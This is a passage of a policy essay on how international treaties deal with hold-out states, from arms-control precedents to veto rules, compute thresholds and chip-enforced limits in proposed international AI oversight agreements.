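|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | India blocked it in the Conference on Disarmament | General Assembly, 158 to 3 | 44 named states | No |
| Landmines, 1997 | The weapons convention agreed on limits but no ban | Separate conference in Oslo | Any 40 | 1999 |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | The weapons convention agreed on no mandate for a treaty | Separate conference in Dublin | Any 30 | 2010 |
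| Arms trade, 2013 | Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a UN conference | General Assembly, 154 to 3 | Any 50 | 2014 |

In both General Assembly votes, states adopted a finished text that had been blocked in consensus negotiations. India blocked the test ban treaty in August 1996, and the Assembly adopted it on 10 September. The Assembly adopted the arms trade treaty five days after it was blocked. An objector that waits until the last day of a negotiation risks being outvoted if the other states can take the draft to a body that votes.

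Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions left the consensus negotiations before there was a text, which let them choose the participants and the rules. At the landmine conference in Oslo, a two-thirds majority could decide. The United States joined late and asked for an exception for the mines in Korea and a delay of several years. A consensus body would probably have granted at least some of this. The conference refused, and the United States withdrew its proposals and didn't sign the treaty.

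The landmine treaty is strict, but it doesn't bind the United States, Russia, China, India or Pakistan. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. It also had some influence on outsiders. For years the United States largely kept to a policy close to the treaty's terms, although in 2024 it agreed to send mines to Ukraine.

Recently, the mine ban treaty has started to lose members because Russia is outside it. By early 2026 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had all withdrawn, citing the threat from Russia. Giving up mines was a small sacrifice while war seemed unlikely, but once war seemed possible, these countries were no longer willing to go without a weapon that Russia was using in large numbers.

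### How entry-into-force rules bring the hold-out back

A treaty usually binds nobody until enough states have ratified it, and its negotiators decide what counts as enough. The nuclear test ban takes effect only when all 44 states that took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear reactors have ratified it. Some nuclear powers didn't want to be bound while India, Pakistan and Israel stayed free to test. India objected to being one of the 44.

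The treaty's supporters got around India's veto over the text by going to the General Assembly. But the treaty could enter into force only if all 44 listed states ratified it, which gave India and 43 other states a veto at that stage. Even if each of the 44 had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would ratify would be only about 10%.

Thirty years later, nine ratifications are still missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but didn't ratify. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to match the United States.

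The treaty has had an effect even though it isn't in force. Its preparatory organisation runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, and North Korea is the only state known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion this century. But on-site inspections can't begin until the treaty is in force, so the hold-outs have limited members to detecting tests from a distance. For an AI treaty, on-site inspections would be more important than remote detection.

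Letting a treaty take effect once its members account for a set share of the problem is safer than requiring named states to ratify, though it can also create a hold-out. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by industrialised countries that accounted for at least 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. The United States accounted for 36%, so after it pulled out in 2001 the rest had 64%, and any state with more than about 9% could keep the treaty from taking effect. Russia had 17%. It ratified in late 2004, a few months after the EU agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the WTO.

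The treaties on cluster munitions and landmines took effect after any 30 and any 40 states ratified them, so no single state could block them. The drawback of this rule is that a treaty can start without the states whose weapons caused the concern. Founders of an AI treaty could set a different threshold for each duty. Accident reporting might begin once any ten states had joined, and limits on training large models only once members held, say, 70% of the world's advanced chips. A leading AI state could then still delay the limits, but not the reporting.

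### Going ahead inside the EU

Enhanced cooperation, the EU procedure behind the 2025 loan to Ukraine, needs at least nine member states. It is a last resort for when the Union as a whole can't reach its aim within a reasonable time. Outside foreign policy, a qualified majority can authorise it. After that, all members may attend the discussions, but only the participants vote and are bound by the outcome. Others can join later.

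The common European patent shows that going ahead without the hold-outs can work. Spain and Italy objected to a system based on English, French and German, so the other 25 EU states of the time went ahead in 2011. Spain and Italy challenged the decision in court and lost. Italy joined in 2015; by then its refusal no longer blocked the system and only kept Italy out of it.

Eleven states had less success with a tax on financial transactions. They got permission to introduce one in 2013 but never agreed on its terms. EU tax law requires unanimity even within the smaller group, so each of the eleven could hold out against the other ten.

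### A separate treaty on autonomous weapons

States that want binding rules on autonomous weapons now have to decide whether to wait for Geneva, where the expert group has until 2028.

Advocates of negotiating elsewhere point to how little the majority's concessions achieved. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that Russia still objected to any mention of prohibitions after the majority had settled for a mix of binding and non-binding elements. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to pursue rules elsewhere, and quotes the political theorist Elke Schwarz, who thinks the outcome "calls into question the viability of the current negotiating framework". InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officers also want states to be ready for a process outside the convention.

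According to Anews, the Red Cross called the conference a missed opportunity and urged states to find a way to hold the negotiations that 163 of them had voted for in New York, but it did not name a forum. Human Rights Watch had already argued in 2021 for either a stand-alone process or one under the General Assembly.

States could also start negotiations under the convention itself. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points to Article 8, under which any party can propose a new protocol and a majority (at least 65) can have the UN secretary-general call a conference open to all states. By August, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, one more than needed. Some might not request a conference, though, because the experts then weakened the draft, and supporting a text is easier than defying Russia and the United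 States over procedure. Article 8 also may not remove the veto. Russia would certainly point out that, under the article, such a conference adopts a protocol in the same manner as the convention, which states adopted by consensus.

The main argument against a separate treaty is that the states with the most advanced weapons wouldn't join, as Singapore's delegate said before the conference. Defenders of the Geneva process also think it has just achieved something. Its president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that the agreement shows diplomacy can deliver tangible results even in a deeply divided world, InfoCom reports. A rival negotiation would also give reluctant governments an excuse to do even less in Geneva.

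The landmine precedent is weaker here than campaigners suggest. Anyone can photograph a mine, but a software change can let a drone attack without the human approval it previously needed. Outsiders would find it harder to see who was breaking the rule, so public shaming would be less effective. A separate treaty looks more promising as a way to keep autonomous weapons from criminals and other non-state groups. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR these groups can easily buy or build such weapons. A hundred states could tighten controls on sales and components without Russia's signature, though this would not stop Russian exports.

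Preparing a separate treaty could also help in Geneva, even if nobody used it. If the treaty's supporters had a text and a host country ready by 2028, they would have an alternative to accepting a bad offer, and Russia, which wants the subject to stay in Geneva, would have a reason to make a better one.

### Which states an AI agreement can do without

Leaving out a state with little AI industry often does almost no harm, unless developers could move there to avoid the members' limits. If the nine limit large training runs and a tenth country has cheap electricity and no limits, developers can build there, just as chemical companies might have moved to countries outside the ozone treaty. Members would then need a rule against sending advanced chips to non-members. The rule could work because only a few countries make the chips and the machines that produce them. Under such a rule, a small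 state that wants data centres would lose a lot by staying outside.

The situation is different when H is a leading developer. In the earlier example, each of the nine lost 4 by complying and gained only 3 without H, so going ahead left them worse off. But the loss of 4 applies to one particular measure. If each would lose only 1 under a lighter measure and gain 2 without H, they should adopt it without waiting. Shared testing of models before hospitals or power companies use them might be such a measure, because it protects the members who do it whether or not H takes part. A limit on how powerful AI systems may become is not, because most of the danger it addresses would be in H's laboratories.

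Members can regulate some of H's conduct through their own markets. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell AI in the EU wherever they are based, so an American developer selling there has to follow it even though the United States never agreed to it. This resembles the ozone treaty's import rule. But the Act mostly leaves out research on models before they reach the market, so it does little to constrain what a laboratory builds for its own use. A company can also sell its newest model elsewhere first.

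Tougher trade pressure on a leading developer would be risky. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all supply things that American AI companies need, but they rely on the United States for their defence. China depends less on the other members in this way, and has spent years learning to make its own chips under American export controls. H can also apply trade pressure, as the United States did in the shipping talks of 2025.

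## How proposed AI oversight bodies would handle a hold-out

A treaty limiting the most advanced AI would do little without the United States and China, and neither is likely to sign one that lets other members outvote it. Researchers have drafted rules for AI oversight bodies in enough detail to work out what a hold-out could block. No government has adopted any of these rules, so we don't know how governments would behave under them.

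### A council of two

The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation. It would halt progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until developers can build it safely. It would restrict AI research, put nearly all AI chips under monitoring and limit the computation used to train a model.

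The training limits are measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Developers could train whatever they liked below 10²² operations, which sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform in about a week. They would need permission between 10²² and 10²⁴. Above 10²⁴, the treaty would ban training, apart from exemptions for uses such as medical technology.

Article III of the proposed treaty sets up an Executive Council and a technical body under a Director-General. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and may later admit others. Every "proactive" decision fails unless the Council reaches consensus, and each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. Other parties to the treaty can suggest amendments and sometimes join the Council's discussions, but they have no vote. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect once the Council's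 members agree on it. Parties outside the Council therefore can't block decisions, but the United States and China, the two potential hold-outs that matter most, still can.

Article III doesn't specify how to count an abstention. Under the usual meaning of consensus, a member that abstains has not objected, so a Council of two could act with only one member in favour. China could then let an inspection go ahead without publicly endorsing it. But Article X requires "approval by consensus" for inspections, and a government could argue that a member that abstains has not approved. On that reading, a member could block a decision by abstaining and truthfully claim that it never voted no.

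### Five decisions with one unwilling member

Suppose H is one of the two Council members, and the other member, G, wants the treaty to work as its authors intended.

The Director-General can lower the training limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change expires after thirty days unless the Council approves it. H can wait for the old limit to return on day 31, and a developer in H planning a large training run can postpone it by a month. The draft leaves open whether the Director-General could then issue the same change again, and whether H could veto it before the thirty days are up.

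H could also refuse every candidate for Director-General. The director serves four years and can serve a second term if the Council agrees, but the draft doesn't provide for a director to stay in office until a successor is appointed. The United States took about two and a half years to disable the WTO's Appellate Body by blocking appointments, because the body had seven seats. Here H would have to block only one appointment, to the post that holds the emergency power over training limits. Recalling a director presumably takes consensus too, so H could protect one that G had lost confidence in.

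But a vacancy would also hurt H. The technical body must approve every transfer of AI chips in advance, even within one country, so if it stopped working, H's companies could not lawfully move chips into a new data centre. A hold-out with a large AI industry might not want the vacancy to last long.

The Council adopts the budget, which only its members fund, and sets each member's share. H could therefore block the budget and withhold its own share, perhaps half of the total. The draft has no rule that last year's budget carries over, as the OSCE's did to keep it running. It does have a partial safeguard, which requires owners to switch off their chips if the technical body finds that it can't tell whether the chips are doing something forbidden. In theory, a hold-out that cut off the inspectors' funding would have to shut down its own data centres, but H could probably veto the finding because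 it would be a decision by the technical body.

H's veto does the most damage when another party wants to inspect a suspicious site. Any party can ask for a challenge inspection, but the Council must approve it by consensus, so H can block an inspection of its own territory or an ally's. Scher and colleagues model the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority stops it. Even after the Council approves a visit, the inspected state has to accept the individual inspectors. It must then open the site within 24 hours, and no state has to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

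G would learn something from a refusal, but perhaps not much. Suppose G thinks there is a 10% chance that a building in H hides an illegal data centre. If H is guilty, it will certainly refuse an inspection. If an innocent H would also refuse half the time, to protect military secrets, a refusal raises G's estimate only to 18%. If an innocent H would refuse just one time in ten, the estimate rises to 53%. Routinely accepting inspections therefore makes any later refusal look much more suspicious, which gives a state with something to hide a reason to start refusing early.

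Besides challenge inspections, the draft provides for continuous monitoring at declared data centres, which needs no new vote for each visit. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort with their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and asylum. These measures help G find out about a secret site, but only an inspection would get its experts inside.

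The last decision is whether to permit a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the facility and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. This applies in every member country, so a laboratory in Germany would need approval from two foreign governments. H could refuse to approve runs by G's companies until it got a concession on something else, but G could immediately do the same to H's companies.

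### What G could do about it

Under Article XII, a party with credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence may act without the Council's permission. It is supposed to start with measures such as sanctions or visa bans, and may sabotage computers or bomb a data centre only as a last resort. The Council reviews such actions afterwards, but if the review also requires consensus, a Council member could block any criticism of its own attack.

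This threat might deter a small country, but it is hard to believe between the United States and China, since both have nuclear weapons. The threat of sanctions is more credible, although the target could retaliate with trade pressure of its own.

H would also have little reason to leave. A state that withdraws must give twelve months' notice, during which it must hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. After that it remains open to attack under Article XII. Scher and colleagues want leaving to be hard because one departure could restart the race. But an unhappy Council member can stay, keep its chips and block whatever it dislikes, so making withdrawal harder also makes holding out from inside more attractive.

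### Vetoing permission and vetoing restriction

H's veto has opposite effects depending on what the Council or its technical body is trying to do.

| Decision | If H blocks it | Effect on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Permit a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The run doesn't start | Holds it back |
| Exempt a safe use, such as medical AI, from the limits | The limits apply | Holds it back |
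| Let a member import chip-making equipment | The equipment stays where it is | Holds it back |
| Lower the training limit | The old limit returns after thirty days | Lets it continue |
| Pause a training run that shows worrying behaviour | The run continues | Lets it continue |
| Cap the yearly production of AI chips | There is no cap | Lets it continue |
| Inspect a suspicious site | Nobody visits | Lets it continue |

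When a hold-out refuses permission, a restriction stays in force. This kind of veto is fairly safe if the treaty is meant to stop something dangerous, because the worst the hold-out can do is stop too much. If a hold-out instead refuses an update, the text of the restriction stays the same, but the restriction gets weaker every year because better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount of computation.

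Estimates differ on how fast the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year, while Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the factor at about six. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a later analysis from MIRI, the treaty authors' own institute, gets 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025. A commenter on its forum version objects that the result depends mainly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of computation. That criticism seems fair, so six is probably the better figure for rough calculations.

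Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a Chinese technology news report. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the same figure to the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. So the draft treaty's ban begins less than a hundredfold below the compute used to train some of the most capable models of 2026.

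If the computation needed to train a given model falls by a factor of g each year, a model that now needs R times the limit can be trained within it after ln R / ln g years. R is 100 for the ban at 10²⁴ and 10,000 for the permission threshold at 10²².

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Years until a run of 10²⁴ matches a 2026 model trained with 10²⁶ | Years until a run of 10²² does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
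| 6 times | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 3.3 |

The last column is more worrying. If H keeps the ban at 10²⁴ for years, G can still offset some of the damage by using its own veto to refuse permission for any run above 10²², but nobody needs permission below that. At a sixfold gain, anyone with a few chips could legally train something like a 2026 frontier model about five years after the treaty's limits froze.

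The treaty also leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Scher and colleagues point out that this limit would have to fall as fast as the computation needed does. Even at their threefold annual rate, it would fall from 16 chips to fewer than two in two years.

These figures assume that algorithms keep improving at the old pace, which the treaty is meant to prevent by banning the research behind those improvements. If the ban slowed research so much that one year's normal progress took five years, a frozen limit would weaken sixfold over those five years, and a hold-out would do much less harm. But the draft lets the technical body change which research is banned as the field changes, and H can veto those changes too.

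### Thresholds that needed changing

Anthropic has already recommended updating one threshold. McCandlish recalled that the company called 10²⁶ operations a starting point when it backed SB 53, California's AI safety law. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks the higher figure alone can miss capable models, and that relying on it left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because the company trains its models more efficiently. This is one company's view of one state's law, but under the draft treaty either Council member could refuse a tenfold change like this.

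机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November 2026 that the leading laboratories agree on a shared limit on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss means a better base model. The laboratories would keep to the limit until they could monitor and understand their models well enough.

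Kaplan replied that developers can use reinforcement learning after pretraining, on tasks such as writing code, to make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 versus 0.902) but also a lower score (137 versus 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

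Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests after training, outside auditors at the laboratories, and a delay before a company uses a new model internally to develop the next one. The draft treaty avoids the specific problem with OpenAI's idea because its definition of training includes reinforcement learning. But governments that agreed to count operations could find in three years that they should be counting something else. A hold-out would then have a much better excuse for delay, since experts would really disagree about what to count instead.

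### Why the authors chose consensus

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for their voting rule. No agreement on AI would work without both the United States and China, so each has to know that the treaty can't be used against it. Keeping the Council small makes the treaty easier to change than it would be if dozens of governments had to agree. Consensus also protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them, and it stops overzealous officials from imposing restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit.

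The first reason is the strongest. In a council of two, a majority is both members, so requiring consensus makes no difference until a third member joins. It then matters a great deal, because every new member gets a veto over every update. The related draft published alongside Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which lets a majority of the council change technical definitions, would work better for a larger council.

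The argument about pressure to relax the limits supports a veto only over raising them, but the draft also gives members a veto over lowering them. Scher and colleagues recognise that treaties that are hard to amend need another way to get stronger, and they point to the review conferences that nuclear treaty members hold every five years. The conferences in their draft would meet every three years. At a sixfold yearly gain, a limit weakens by a factor of 216 between conferences, and the conference could only discuss the problem because the Council handles amendments.

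The worry about overzealous restrictions deserves more weight than supporters of a strict treaty may want to give it. Whoever controlled the technical body could set a limit on training low enough to shut down useful research, and might have commercial or political motives for doing so.

### Rules built into the chips

Another proposal would have AI chips enforce the rules. *Part III* of a series for the British research agency ARIA (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips with a built-in security processor that blocks forbidden computations. It might, for example, block any training run above a set size unless the model had passed safety tests. The chip accepts new rules only if they carry the right cryptographic signatures, so no single state could rewrite them.

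The signatures the chip requires then determine the voting rule. In the basic version, a few major states or blocs act as approvers, and all of them must sign every update, so each has a veto. Smaller countries could share one approver. Aarne and Petrie accept that the approver most willing to take risks will decide how strict the rules can be. This is an instance of Underdal's law of the least ambitious programme.

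The alternative is to require only k out of n votes. Large states could have several votes, and big multinational companies might bargain for one. A single hold-out could no longer block an update, but the others could gang up on one state. They might pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip or model used mainly in that state, either over a political quarrel or to force a leading developer to share its technology. If seven out of ten votes were enough, a leading AI state with three votes could not block such a rule, so it would demand at least four votes or a place as a named approver.

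Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto in practice. They think states might accept a vote instead if they were unsure enough about who its target would be. Investors buying new government bonds had that uncertainty, but the leading AI states can guess who would be targeted.

Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, to make sure that every chip switched to the newest version. If the approvers couldn't agree on the next version and there was no fallback, every chip would lock. One hold-out could then stop everybody's AI work and demand almost anything for its signature. The basic version of the design therefore lets a majority of approvers extend the current rules, so a hold-out can't lock the chips, but it can still stop the rules from getting stricter.

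Either version could go badly wrong if one state secretly found a way to break the mechanism on its own chips. If chips lock without that state's signature, it can refuse to sign and disable its rivals' chips while its own keep running. If a majority can extend the old rules, it can still refuse to sign an update that would repair the flaw. Aarne and Petrie think fear of this could make the arrangement unacceptable to important states.

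Making extensions easier creates another problem. If one approver's signature were enough for an extension, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If there are only three approvers and an extension takes two, any two of them can use that power to demand concessions from the third.

Another option is to keep the lock on purpose for chips used in AI research. Development would then continue only while every major state consented, so any one of them could veto it. Chips that only run existing models could fall back on a basic set of permitted uses. This fallback would also make a k-of-n vote easier to accept, since an outvoted state could keep using its existing AI. But the fallback rules would be very hard to build into early versions of the chips, and a leading developer would be unlikely to accept letting its rivals shut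 down its research.

### Voting rules in other proposals

Few proposals detail how an AI oversight body would handle a hold-out. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, lists the choice between consensus and a simple majority among the questions designers still have to answer. *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) partly answers that question. It proposes a Global AI Treaty Organisation that would start with a single aim all states can share, preventing a catastrophe caused by AI. Governments could veto its basic ethical standards. Companies would also be members, partly because Bayer thinks industry agrees on standards faster than rival states do.

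| Proposal | Who decides | How it adopts stricter rules | If members can't agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft superintelligence treaty, Scher and colleagues | The United States and China at first | Consensus, with a veto over the technical body | Existing limits stay |
| Draft published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book | An executive council | Majority for technical definitions and methods | Existing definitions stay |
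| Chip rules with named approvers, Aarne and Petrie | A few major states or blocs | Every approver signs | A majority can extend the current rules; otherwise chips lock |
| Chip rules with a vote, Aarne and Petrie | Member states, perhaps some companies | k of n votes | Depends on the rule for extensions |
| Global AI Treaty Organisation, Bayer | Governments, with companies as members | Governments can veto basic ethical standards; working groups write technical ones | Not specified |

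Bayer's split resembles the one in the ozone treaty, where governments kept their vetoes over the main commitments but not over details. The split might work well for technical standards. However, the proposal leaves enforcement to member states, so a government that lost an argument in a working group could decline to enforce the result, even without a veto.

### Redrafting the thirty-day clause

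The clause in the draft treaty that most helps a hold-out is the one under which an emergency change lapses after thirty days. It could instead read:

> A change that lowers a threshold stays in effect until every member of the Executive Council votes to end it. The Director-General may not lower a threshold by more than a factor of six in any twelve months. A change that raises a threshold lapses after thirty days unless every member votes to keep it. An abstention is not a vote to end or to keep a change. The veto in paragraph 3 does not apply to this clause.

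H could no longer get the old limit back by waiting. It would have to persuade G to vote to end the change, because an abstention by either member would leave the stricter limit in place. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, the director could lower the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to about 2.8 × 10²² operations over two years. The largest legal run would then produce a model no more capable than a run of 10²⁴ operations would have produced at the start. Both members would keep their veto over individual training runs and over any permanent increase in the limits.

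A serious drawback of the new clause is that a director with G's support could tighten the limits faster than the danger grew. If the research ban reduced the yearly gain from algorithms to about 1.4 times, the cap would still allow a sixfold cut, roughly four times as large as necessary. A lower cap would reduce this risk but leave the limits too loose if progress was faster than expected. At a 16-fold yearly gain, even a sixfold cut would let the limits weaken by a factor of 2.7 each year.

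The burden might also fall unevenly. If G's developers had more efficient methods than H's, G would lose less from a lower limit and could support one for commercial reasons. H couldn't easily leave, since it would have to give up its chips. A government that noticed this during the negotiations might refuse to sign, and then there would be no limits. Applying the clause only for the first three years might make it easier to accept, though H could then wait for it to expire.

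H would also have a strong reason to hold out over the director's appointment. The director's decisions would be so much harder to reverse that the appointment would become the most valuable thing left to veto. The treaty could keep a director in office until the Council agreed on a successor, but then any member that liked the current director could reject every replacement.
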